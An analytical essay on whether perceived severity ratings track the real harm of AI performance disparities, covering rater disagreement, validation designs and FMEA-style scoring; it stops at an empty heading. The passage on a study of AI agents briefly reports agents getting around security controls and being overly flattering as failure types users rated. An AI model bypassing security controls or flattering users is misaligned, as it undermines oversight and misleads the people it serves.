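These levels add up harm across everyone affected, so they measure something different from severity as defined at the start. Losing $300,000 because of a faulty fraud detector may ruin a person, but the loss is "minor" on this scale if nobody else is hurt, whereas taking ten dollars each from 50 million people is "severe". A government can use the results to compare AI risks as a whole, but a product team can't use them to judge whether one wrong transcript hurts a user more than another.

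Across the risks, the experts' averages clustered around "substantial", and they disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. Discrimination has many precedents, but the experts' comments on it still differ widely. The expert who put 70% on "substantial" gave "catastrophic" a probability of zero. Another thought that even with precautions it would be hard to keep losses under $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, which is the threshold for catastrophe. That expert included governments' deliberate use of AI against minorities, and acknowledged that others might class this as a different risk.

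One expert asked what the harm from unequal performance should be compared with. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert estimated that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, but asked whether all of them should count if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get. Two experts who agree on every fact about the formula could still rate its harm differently if they compare it with different alternatives.

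The panel's composition may also have affected the ratings. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three research contributions. Most were men (68%) and came from Europe or North America (79%). They judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but they were on the panel as specialists. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than their peers.

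### Error, knowledge and values

Two people may rate the same harm differently because one has made a mistake, one knows something the other does not, or they care about different things. The explanations in the image-search study include likely examples of each. Someone who checked the wedding pictures for racial diversity but never thought about same-sex couples probably overlooked something. The 36 people who saw that groups were missing but could not tell whether it mattered did not know the consequences. And people who agree that most chief executives are white men may still disagree about whether a search engine should show the world as it is.

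A team can try to tell these causes of disagreement apart. Careless errors should change when the same person rates the same harm again, and a clear definition should reduce misunderstandings. The Delphi method has several rounds partly for this reason, though experts may also converge because they defer to the majority. If raters differ because some know more than others, telling everyone what happened to people after the error should narrow the gap, although the hiring experiment shows that information can have other effects. If raters still differ when they agree about the facts, they probably have different values.

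In their own results, Saeri and colleagues similarly regard disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk as mostly factual, so that better evidence could settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible as mostly a matter of values. Disagreement about severity can be of either kind. Evidence can establish how many hours a person spends correcting transcripts, but how to weigh many small harms against one large one is a judgement that no survey can settle. Jakesch and colleagues likewise say of their own data that a majority's preference for one value over another is not necessarily right.

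Group averages also hide a lot of disagreement within groups. Among people of marginalised genders, 30.9% did not rate the professors and doctors as harmful, while 45.2% of men rated them as harmful. A team that asks its only female engineer for "the women's view" may therefore get an answer that most women disagree with.

### Averaging, separating or weighting

How a team should use the ratings depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose ten people rate two harms on a seven-point scale, and two of the ten belong to the group that suffers harm A. Those two give harm A a 6, the other eight give it a 3, and all ten give harm B a 4.

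| Way of combining the ratings | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 3.6 | 4 |
| Median of all ten | 3 | 4 |
| Average with each group counting for half | 4.5 | 4 |
| Affected raters only | 6 | 4 |

These invented numbers show that the method of combining ratings can determine which harm ranks first. A plain average makes sense if the ratings differ because of random errors. If the two affected people know about consequences that the others have missed, the average of 3.6 mostly reflects how many uninformed people took part. If the raters disagree because they hold different values, none of the four figures is correct, and choosing one means choosing whose values count.

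Reporting each group's ratings separately avoids making that choice by accident. "3 from most people, 6 from those affected" shows readers a disagreement worth investigating, which an average of 3.6 would not show. Separate reporting requires more raters, because each group needs enough of them for a reliable estimate. If 60% of 25 raters from a group call a harm severe, the true share in that group could be from about 41% to 79%. With 100 raters for each of the 60 combined groups in the earlier example, a study would need 6,000 people.

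Kingsley and colleagues want practitioners to prioritise the views of marginalised groups. The main argument for doing so is that affected people know things others do not, and the main difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. In Kingsley and colleagues' study, personal experience of discrimination predicted higher ratings but race did not, and giving extra weight to every non-white rater would have lowered the score for the weddings and couples. For a speech recogniser, it would make more sense to look for people whose speech such systems often get wrong than for people of a certain race, many of whom may speak the standard dialect.

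Self-interest is another objection, since Mechanical Turk workers who failed the test thought less of the algorithm even when it was unbiased. But people whom a system serves well also have a self-interested reason to leave it alone, and there are usually more of them. None of these studies compared ratings with measured harm, so they don't show whether affected people's ratings are more accurate.

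A high rating from the affected group should be enough to move a disparity up the list of what to test first, even if everyone else is unconcerned. A team that acts on an exaggerated rating wastes one test, but if it ignores an accurate rating, the disparity may stay untested. The argument is weaker for dividing a fixed repair budget, because money spent on one group's problem is unavailable for another's.

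### The burden on the people asked

Severity ratings are cheap to collect. Kingsley and colleagues paid $12 an hour for a task that took under nine minutes on average, so about 8,700 ratings from 2,179 people cost roughly $3,700 in wages. By comparison, the diary study of African American users cost $4,500 in payments to 30 people.

The larger burden is on the raters. Biased output is often offensive, and the people best placed to judge it are the people it insults. Members of small groups also get more than their share of the work. If a team wants 100 raters from a group that makes up 2% of the population and 100 from everyone else, each member of the small group is 49 times as likely to be asked. Many companies asking the same few people will wear them out, particularly if nothing changes as a result.

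Kingsley and colleagues suggest sharing the work with "allies", such as people who have friends or relatives in a marginalised group or who have faced discrimination of another kind. Allies did give higher ratings. In the study's hypotheses, giving a higher rating counts as being more likely to "detect" harmful bias, but a high rating isn't necessarily accurate, so this result is weaker support than it seems. Allies might exaggerate some harms and miss others that their friends have never mentioned.

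Kingsley and colleagues also propose checklists of possible harms, which would put less strain on people. A prompt to consider gender and sexual orientation as well as race might have changed the minds of some of the 31 people who thought the pictures were diverse enough. It would probably have had less effect on the 47 who thought a search engine only has to match the query.

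## Is perceived severity a valid proxy for actual harm?

Nobody has yet shown that perceived severity tracks the harm AI errors do. Whether it does probably depends on who is judging, and the phrase is used for three kinds of judgement. A sufferer's report comes from someone who has experienced the error, such as a woman with a strong accent whose phone keeps misdialling. A peer's prediction comes from someone in a similar position who has met similar errors but has to imagine this one, such as a neighbour with the same accent. An outsider's guess comes from someone with no such experience, such as the engineer who built the phone's speech recogniser.

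The studies described so far collected different mixtures of reports, peers' predictions, and guesses. Black participants in the voice assistant experiment gave reports. In the image-search study, women who rated a page of male doctors were making something close to a peer's prediction, while men were guessing. The text-prediction team's ratings of harm to dialect speakers were mostly guesses. Evidence that reports are accurate would therefore not justify relying on guesses.

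### Testing the proxy

A severity rating has content validity if it reflects how much people lose, for how long, whether they can recover and whether small losses build up, and nothing else. That requires a definition of severity. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, describe four steps in measuring something like unfairness: choose the broad concept, define it and break it into parts, devise a way to score it, and apply that method to data. They argue that people often neglect the definition. A manager who asks colleagues "how severe would this be?" has also skipped it, so each colleague will use their own.

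How much benefit a rater sees in something can also affect their severity rating. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate the benefits and risks of 24 activities, and found that individuals who saw more benefit in an activity saw much less risk in it. Developers usually believe in what they are building, so they may rate its harms low for the same reason.

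Convergent validity would require ratings to agree with other measures of the same harm, such as the hours people lose. The closest evidence comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. The study did not compare groups of users. Each of 73 experienced users read about five of 23 ways an agent can fail, rated how serious each was from 1 to 5, and described how they would deal with it. One participant had thrown away everything the agent had done and redone the repair by hand, yet rated the failure "slightly serious". Another had discarded an overbuilt piece of work and rated the failure "not at all serious". Mittal and colleagues remark that these ratings do not reflect the work described. They picked the two cases out of 365 responses, so we can't tell how common the mismatch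 is.

Severity ratings also have to be reliable before they can be a valid proxy for harm. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) developed a set of questions to measure how severely people reacted to chatbot errors, but kept only two items because the full scales were too unreliable. On those two items, reactions to biased answers, invented answers and plain factual mistakes did not differ significantly (p = .08). The three kinds of error may be about equally upsetting, but a noisy scale could also hide a real difference.

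Severity ratings have predictive validity only if they predict what happens to people. A brief search of one large archive of research papers found no study that compared severity ratings of AI errors with measured consequences of the same errors, though one may exist elsewhere. Mittal and colleagues found that the failure rated most severe, an agent getting around security controls, also reduced people's willingness to delegate more than other failures did. But the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and the study did not observe what they did afterwards.

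Even observing what people do could mislead researchers, because people don't always abandon a product that harms them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that errors, including consequential ones, did not significantly change how people used AI if they felt it expanded what they could do. One participant, a German lawyer, kept using chatbots for translation at work although she had trouble telling their wrong answers from right ones. The people who most need a tool may put up with the most harm from it, so a study that measured harm by how many people stopped using the tool would rate their harm as low.

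Consequential validity depends on what happens when a team acts on its ratings, and the workshops with AI teams stopped before that point. Truong and colleagues cite research on a related kind of score, in which software meant to measure harm also caused it. The software rated how toxic a piece of text was without accounting for dialect or cultural context, and it flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

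### How the ratings go wrong

Vivid harms tend to get too much weight. People judge an event to be common if they can easily think of examples (the availability heuristic). *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) showed how far this can distort estimates of the causes of death. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) recounts that people learned that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the number of deaths from 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated dramatic causes, such as homicide and fire, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as stroke and diabetes.

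Those judgements were about frequency, but the same habit can distort ratings of severity when one kind of error has many possible outcomes. A false match in a face-recognition search may waste a few hours of police time or, as in the Tennessee case, lead to six months in jail. Someone asked how severe a false match is will probably think of the jail term and rate the worst case, whereas harm per error is an average over all the outcomes.

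Raters tend to underrate small harms that recur, because they usually picture a single episode. Losing 20 seconds to a misheard command is trivial, but ten such losses a day add up to about 20 hours a year. People don't seem to do this multiplication unprompted. In an experiment reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that sometimes failed to spot people in pictures. Ratings fell as failures increased but levelled off after the third, with averages of 55.5 when the system failed on three pictures, 56.1 for four to nine, and 57.8 for ten. This evidence is indirect, because participants were rating the system's performance rather than anyone's suffering, but severity ratings that levelled off in the same way would miss most of the accumulated harm.

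Outsiders also fail to see the work people do to get around errors. One speaker on the Gulf Coast told Liang and Wassink about slowing down and pronouncing everything deliberately, as if "talking to a foreigner". This felt awkward, but an observer would have seen only a successful request. A Tucson participant put much more thought into speaking to the device than into ordinary speech, which an observer would also have missed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain why outsiders don't notice what they are missing. People looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and judged how complete it was. Those who saw a version with half of the causes removed judged it about as complete as those who saw the full one. Professional mechanics, with 15 years of experience on average, did little better. Similarly, a developer who lists the consequences of an error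 but leaves out users' workarounds may think the list is complete.

Raters also use scales differently. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 study in which people gave the least risky of 30 activities a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. The highest average risk score was 250 in 1978 and 77 in the repeat, yet the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Scores from the two groups could not have been combined into one list, which is another reason to have the same people rate every harm.

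Finally, people who live with a harm may get used to it and understate how severe it is. Another Gulf Coast speaker told Liang and Wassink that voice technology should suit everyone's speech and culture, but then dismissed the problem because "most things aren't inclusive". That person would probably rate the exclusion as low in severity, even though being used to it doesn't reduce the loss.

In the study of AI agents, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe on the five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users know practical remedies. These users may also have experienced milder versions of the failure, and people whom an agent had badly hurt may have stopped using agents and so never joined the study. The lower ratings could therefore reflect better knowledge of the harm,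 or they could underestimate it.

Asking people to recall failures they have experienced does not solve this. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example before showing any, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned an agent being too flattering or positive, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it.

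### Patients and the public

Health researchers have faced the adaptation problem for decades. To compare treatments, they place each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They can ask patients to value their own state or ask the general public to value a description of it, and patients usually give higher values. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) is a commentary on this discrepancy.

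*Patient versus general population health state valuations* reports average values for the health of 483 people with low back pain, on a scale where 1 is full health. The average was 0.731 using the patients' valuations and 0.632 using the public's. Ten years of back pain would therefore be equivalent to losing 2.7 years of healthy life by the patients' values and 3.7 by the public's. An official who used the public's values would value a cure about 37% more highly than one who used the patients' values. A larger study, *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, found a gap of 0.069 among 5,037 people with chronic back pain.

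*Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives several possible explanations for this gap. Patients adapt, physically and emotionally. Healthy people focus on what an illness takes away and overlook what it leaves unchanged (the focusing illusion). Very ill people may rate minor conditions as less severe because they compare them with their own.

The back-pain figures fit poorly with adaptation, the best-known explanation. If patients rated their health higher because they had got used to the pain, the gap should grow with time. But it was largest, at 0.115, for people with acute pain, who had had the least time to adapt. It was 0.059 for those in the next stage and 0.092 for those with chronic pain.

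Part of the gap between patients' and the public's values may come from what each group is asked to judge. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, but patients gave higher values when they judged their own health and the public judged a description. With one technique, which asks how many years of life people would give up for better health, patients' values were lower than the public's. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) argued that most of the observed differences probably come from how the values were measured. Patients and healthy people may also interpret the rating scale differently, which *It must be awful for them* investigates.

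The direction of the gap does not carry over to AI. Outsiders rate illness as worse than patients do, whereas women rated the image searches as more harmful than men did. A likely reason is that people fear illness, while few people who speak a standard dialect have thought about what it is like when a machine can't understand them. Outsiders could overrate a harm they dread and underrate one they haven't thought about, so a team can't correct its guesses by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

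The similar values for hypothetical states are a more useful finding, though discouraging for peer predictions. If having been ill makes little difference to how people judge an illness on paper, then belonging to an affected group may also help less than one would hope when its members judge a written description of an error. It would be safer to ask people about errors they have experienced.

Adaptation also means something different for AI users than for patients. Patients who adapt to an illness may really be happier, and there is a serious argument for counting that, but users who "adapt" to a speech recogniser have often taken on permanent extra work, or given up dictation and stopped noticing its failures. Health researchers have not settled whether patients' values or the public's should count, even though they have standard descriptions of illness and a common scale. *Whom should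 we ask?* reviewed 82 articles that argue for one side or the other, and sorted the arguments into 16 themes in favour of patients' values and 19 in favour of the public's.

### Dread, deaths and moral judgement

Risk researchers have the advantage of being able to compare people's judgements with a count of deaths. *Rating the Risks* made this comparison for 25 activities and technologies. Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths closely, while lay people's followed them only moderately. Lay ratings depended heavily on how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many people they thought would die in a disastrous year.

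The pattern persisted when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study. Their 33 American participants judged the risk of dying from each activity and gave nuclear power an average of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people. On a seven-point scale of dread, nuclear power scored 5.3 and motor vehicles 2.6. The whole ranking had changed little in 35 years, so people can agree for decades on a judgement that doesn't match the death toll. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey again found that dread and unfamiliarity organised the average ratings, but the evidence was weaker for individuals, so a model of how people see risk may describe few members of a team.

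For AI teams, this implies that a severity rating is not an estimate of expected losses, even when raters are asked for one. The particular pattern may not carry over to AI, because participants were judging deadly hazards to a whole society, including how often they occur, and most harms from performance disparities are neither deadly nor dramatic.

Departures from the death toll also aren't always errors, because people can know which risks kill more and still think that some deaths are worse wrongs than others. Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, asking them to compare the risks in pairs. They knew quite well which ones killed more people, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. (People can overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, as in the earlier misjudgements, and still put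 them in roughly the right order.) But their priorities for public spending depended more on how unfair a risk was to its victims and how far the government had a duty to prevent it. They ranked terrorism third in priority and only 51st in deadliness, about level with bicycle accidents.

### The case for using it anyway

Friedman's result supports one of the better arguments for perceived severity, that it can capture moral information that measures of lost time and money leave out. An innocent man who spends a night in a cell after a false match may lose less money than a firm whose invoices a recogniser garbles, but nearly everyone would say that he has suffered the graver harm. Ranking the two harms by hours and dollars lost would put them in the wrong order. Slovic and colleagues similarly think that lay people have a richer idea of risk than most technical experts, and a guide from the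 National Academies calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived. The guide's claim goes too far for AI errors, since whether a wrong dose reached a patient is a matter of fact. A single severity rating also can't show whether the rater thought a harm was large or thought it was unjust, and the two may call for different responses.

Some harms consist of how a person feels, so her perception of them is not a proxy for anything else. If a woman says that she felt humiliated when a device could not understand her in front of colleagues, her report is the evidence, and no instrument could show that she didn't. An observer's judgement doesn't have the same authority. Teleki and colleagues point to research in which software trained on outsiders' labels of speakers' emotions did poorly at matching the emotions that speakers themselves reported. But the woman may not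 know whether her colleagues thought less of her afterwards, or whether other people experience worse harm.

Another argument for using perceived severity is that actual harm can't be measured before a product exists, because there are no users to follow. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a method for examining an idea for an AI system before anyone builds it. One step is to judge, in discussion with the people concerned, how serious an error would be. The alternative at that stage is to ignore severity, which would mean treating a wrong song recommendation as equal to a wrong drug dose.

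And a rough ranking may be good enough. Suppose a team has a long list of disparities and can examine only the top-rated tenth. If ratings and true severity both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then

average severity of the chosen tenth ≈ overall average + 1.75 × r standard deviations

Choosing with a perfect measure would gain 1.75 standard deviations, and choosing at random would gain nothing. Ratings with a correlation of only 0.4 with actual harm would gain 0.7, which is a lot for ratings that take an afternoon to collect.

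This is the most persuasive argument for the proxy, but it assumes that rating errors are spread evenly across groups. If raters underrate harm to one group, the disparities affecting that group may never reach the top tenth, even if the ratings work well for everyone else. Whether the correlation holds for the groups the team knows least is therefore more important than how large it is.

### How to validate the proxy

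A validation study would rate the perceived severity of a set of disparities, measure how much each one harms the people affected, and compare the two rankings. About 30 disparities would be a reasonable start, from products as different as music players and interview software. They should include easily overlooked, repeated failures as well as dramatic ones, or the study could not detect the biases described above.

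Three panels would rate each disparity on the list: people who have experienced that failure, members of the same group who haven't, and developers from outside the group. No one in the first panel will have experienced all 30 failures, so each person would rank the ones they know alongside a few that everybody ranks, which would link the lists. All raters need to answer the same question, such as how much a typical affected user loses over three months. Asking about a single error would leave out harm that accumulates over repeated errors, and asking about society would mix severity with the number of people affected.

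Researchers could measure the harm without giving anyone a worse product by studying repairs that a company already plans to release. If a random half of the affected users get the improved version three months early, the difference between the halves shows how much harm the repair prevents. The researchers would record time, money, workarounds, distress and, where possible, other people's reactions. Affected users should help choose these outcomes, much as Teleki and colleagues propose that users define success in evaluations of expressive speech devices. The outcomes and the severity ratings must come from different people. Otherwise, affected users' ratings would look accurate partly because the same people supplied both.

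With 30 users in each half, the study would need 1,800 people and could reliably detect only fairly large effects, about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The outcomes have no common unit, so the researchers should publish a separate ranking for each before combining them. Rare catastrophes would need a different method, such as tracing known cases back to their causes.

The table shows how the comparison would work, with invented ranks for six disparities (1 is the most severe).

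| Disparity | Measured harm | Sufferers | Peers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in medical notes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Garbled job interviews | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Daily voice assistant failures | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Misheard directions while driving | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One offensive caption | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong songs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a disparity and n is the number of disparities,

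ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the developers, the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43. For the peers ρ is 0.71, and for the sufferers it is 0.77. But a team that could repair only two disparities would fix just one of the two worst, whichever panel's ranking it followed. If it followed the sufferers' ranking, it would miss the wrong doses, perhaps because patients don't know that dictation caused them. The study should therefore also report how much harm a team would prevent by following each panel, and which groups it would overlook.

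Six disparities are far too few for a real study. Even with 30, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Unreliable measurements would also pull the result down:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of harm measure)

If the measures of perceived severity and actual harm had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.47. A low correlation could mean that the raters were wrong or that the researchers had measured the harm badly. The researchers would have to repeat some of the ratings and some of the harm measurements to find out which.

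## How do scoring methods turn judgements into severity scores?

Until someone runs a validation study, teams still have to turn their judgements into an order of priority. Published methods do this by multiplying ratings, looking up a priority in a grid, splitting severity into parts, or computing an index from past incidents. All of them depend on someone's perception of severity, but at different points.

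Suppose a company plans software that transcribes recorded job interviews, and expects it to make more errors with applicants who speak a regional dialect. The team wants to know where to rank this disparity on its list of harms.

### Multiplying three ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a widely used method in safety engineering. A team lists the ways in which a product or process can fail, known as failure modes, along with their causes and effects, and then rates each one. The steps listed in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* call for a multidisciplinary team and usually for 10-point scales with written descriptions of the scores. Vyhmeister and Castane (2024), in *TAI-PRM*, apply the method to AI in manufacturing and use the standard formula:

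risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Occurrence is how likely the failure is, and detection is how hard it is to catch. The team scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, and multiplies the three scores. The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. In the interview software, the dialect errors might get 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which gives 8 × 6 × 9 = 432. The detection score is high because a manager who only reads the transcript can't tell what the applicant said. A music player that plays the wrong song might get 2 × 9 × 1 = 18.

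*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a simplified example for a hospital AI system, in which the scores for severity, occurrence and detection are multiplied to give a risk priority number. A hardware failure scores 5 for severity and 1 each for occurrence and detection, for a total of 5. A model that is not robust and produces faulty output scores 8, 3 and 10, for a total of 240. A clinician's misinterpretation of the data scores 10, 3 and 4, for a total of 120. The unreliable model ranks above the clinician's mistake, despite its lower severity score, because its errors are harder to notice. Including detection makes sense because unnoticed errors often do the most damage, but the formula gives it the same influence as severity, and nothing in the ratings justifies weighting them equally.

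Scores also depend on how the scale describes each level. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a severity of 7 or 8 means a very dissatisfied customer, for example because the product is inoperable, and a 9 or 10 means the failure affects safety and breaks government regulations. If a voice assistant never understands someone's accent, the product is inoperable for that person, so the failure qualifies for a 7 or 8. But a rater who pictures the average customer will see the failure as an occasional annoyance and give it a much lower score.

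### Fairness as the satisfaction of claims

*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) adapts FMEA to fairness. It examines failures in each component of an AI system separately and identifies the user groups that each failure affects, whereas many impact assessments give one risk level for the whole system, mainly to help regulators. When calculating likelihood and severity, it defines fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, an idea associated with the philosopher John Broome. A claim is a reason why a particular person is owed something. On this view, fairness requires that people get shares in proportion to the strength of their claims.

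Suppose a college has 30 hours of human captioning for two deaf students, one of whom needs 40 hours and the other 20. If need determines the strength of a claim, splitting the hours equally satisfies 37.5% of the first student's claim and 75% of the second's. Giving them 20 and 10 hours satisfies half of each claim, so it is fair by this definition even though the students get different amounts.

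This gives raters a more precise question than "how bad would it be?", and it can show that equal service is unfair when some people need the service more. The team applying the definition still has to decide who has a claim, what the claim is to, and how strong it is, although Li and Chignell call the definition objective. The severity the team perceives therefore depends on what it thinks people are owed. In the interview example, the team might decide that every applicant has an equal claim to an accurate transcript, or that the best-qualified applicants have a stronger claim to the job, which would make garbling their answers more unfair than garbling anyone else's.

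Proportional satisfaction also differs from severity because it compares people. If the software garbled every interview equally badly, all the applicants' claims to a transcript would be equally unsatisfied. The result would be fair by this definition, but every applicant would suffer a loss, and a team would have to judge the size of that loss separately.

Tests can replace some of the judgement. Li and Chignell note that the method uses a probability for each failure, but that formal verification and testing could determine likelihoods, or who gets what, with high certainty. For a performance disparity, a disaggregated evaluation could supply the occurrence rating but not the severity rating.

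### Why multiplying ordinal ratings is unsafe

Severity ratings are ordinal, so only their order has meaning, but multiplication treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2. That assumption can determine which harm ranks first. The table compares two invented harms, rated on five-point scales for severity and occurrence, with detection left out for simplicity. The last two columns replace the severity labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order.

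| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Product | Relabelled severity | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

X ranks first with the original labels and Y ranks first with the new ones, although nobody has changed their mind about either harm. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one set of labels to the other.

The reversal happens because X comes first only if

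(severity of Y) / (severity of X) < 5/2

With the original labels this ratio is 2, and with the new ones it is 4. The ranking thus depends on whether Y is more than two and a half times as severe as X, and the raters were never asked that. (If occurrence is also an ordinal rating rather than a real frequency, the figure of 5/2 is just as arbitrary.)

The error can be very large. In the expert survey described earlier, the thresholds for financial loss rise about a hundredfold from one level to the next, so a loss at level 4 is roughly 10,000 times a loss at level 2. If the severities of X and Y differed by that much, and X really happened two and a half times as often, Y would do about 4,000 times as much harm as X, but multiplying the original labels would still rank X first.

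If one harm is rated at least as high as another on both severity and occurrence, and higher on one of them, it ranks higher whatever labels the levels have. When one harm is more severe and the other more frequent, someone has to decide how to weigh severity against frequency. On a grid of five severity levels and five occurrence levels, this applies to 100 of the 300 possible pairs of different cells. Ordinal ratings alone are enough to rank the other two thirds.

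Multiplying the ratings can also give different harms the same score. Three 10-point scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. In the hospital table, a clinician misled by faulty AI output scores 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 2 for detection, for a product of 120. The clinician's own error also scores 120. But the faulty output problem is rated twice as high for occurrence, and the clinician's own error is harder to notice, so they probably need different remedies.

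Averaging ordinal ratings has a similar flaw. Mississippi State University suggests averaging when raters disagree, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. Like the averages in the expert survey, this assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, and the 4 may describe a harm that neither rater had in mind.

Engineers have long known about these problems. Franceschini and Galetto's *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (2001) proposed a way to rank failures from qualitative scales without turning the ratings into arbitrary numbers. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's joint handbook replaced the risk priority number with lookup tables in 2019 because of its mathematical problems. Vyhmeister and Castane still multiplied the three ratings in 2024, and their framework then adds the products for all of a component's failures, so the total also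 depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the ratings.

People usually defend the product as a rough guide, which is reasonable when one harm scores 432 and another 18, particularly if the higher-scoring harm is also rated much more severe. The defence is weak when a small gap decides which harm gets repaired, as when a budget covers ten repairs and the tenth and eleventh harms on the list score 120 and 112.

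### Looking up the priority in a grid

A lookup table avoids multiplication because someone decides in advance which priority belongs to each combination of ratings. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, use this one:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
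| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

A further impact level, "none", is for differences in treatment that the analysts consider justified. If the interview software is likely to make errors that substantially reduce some applicants' opportunities, the risk is high. The method uses no arithmetic, so numbering the levels differently would not change the result.

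But the table still trades off severity against frequency. It gives a moderate harm that is built into a process higher priority than a critical harm that is rare. Some teams would disagree with that ranking, but they can see the relevant cells and argue about them, whereas in a formula the same kind of trade-off is hidden.

The definitions of the levels also allow some double counting. A critical impact may involve "structural or systemic unfairness", and the highest likelihood level is for hazards embedded in the rules or structure of a process. A systemic problem can therefore raise both the severity and the likelihood rating of a hazard. Similarly, low impact means minor unfairness to a limited number of people, so the number of people is part of the severity rating.

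In an early trial, three analysts applied the method to an invented hiring process and found eight hazards, including recruiters' overreliance on the AI's ranking of candidates. Twelve academics in two focus groups found the procedure clear, but pointed out that the ratings of impact and likelihood were subjective, and asked for better definitions and examples. Broccia and colleagues then applied the method to hiring at a machinery company and a public university, where staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate. This is better evidence that the method can find hazards than that it can rank them, because staff can recognise a hazard as real even if the analysts rated its impact incorrectly.

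The disparate performance matrix in *AI Mismatches* is a grid for use when an AI system is still only an idea. It is one of seven grids based on 774 examples of AI: 261 cases of harm, 449 industry case studies and 64 widely used applications. The horizontal axis is the disparity that a team expects between groups, and the vertical axis is how important it is to avoid a disparity. Each axis has three steps, and the nine cells range from uncoloured (low risk) through yellow and pink to red.

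The two judgements need different kinds of knowledge. An engineer can estimate the expected disparity from experience with similar systems. *AI Mismatches* gives the example of face recognition, which may work about equally well for everyone at an office entrance but less equally at an airport, where conditions vary more. The importance of avoiding the disparity depends on the "ethical, social, or financial consequences of unequal outcomes", so perceived severity is used in this second judgement. The interview software would probably be in or near the red corner, because speech recognisers often do worse on non-standard dialects and the errors could affect who gets a job.

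Financial consequences belong in a severity judgement when they fall on applicants. If the team counts the company's legal bills or lost customers, the vertical axis partly measures business risk. The teams described earlier tended to mix harm with publicity and the value of customers, and they cannot separate these on a single axis.

Another weakness is in a supporting grid, where teams consider whether users expect errors, because expected errors may feel less severe. That makes sense for a step counter, where users don't need an exact figure. But speakers of under-represented dialects often expect a speech recogniser to fail because it has failed them for years. If the team took that expectation as a sign of mild harm, it would rate the harm as least severe for the people who get the worst service.

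The grid is also coarse. If a team placed the 600 combinations of groups and uses from the earlier example in nine cells, each cell would hold 67 on average, and the grid would not rank the combinations within a cell. This coarseness matters less if the team uses the grid to change its plans rather than to rank repairs. *AI Mismatches* retells the case of an image recogniser that labelled female doctors as nurses, where a simple redesign would label both doctors and nurses "medical professionals". Likewise, the company could drop the transcripts and have managers listen to the interviews, without deciding exactly how severe the errors would have been.

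### Splitting severity into parts

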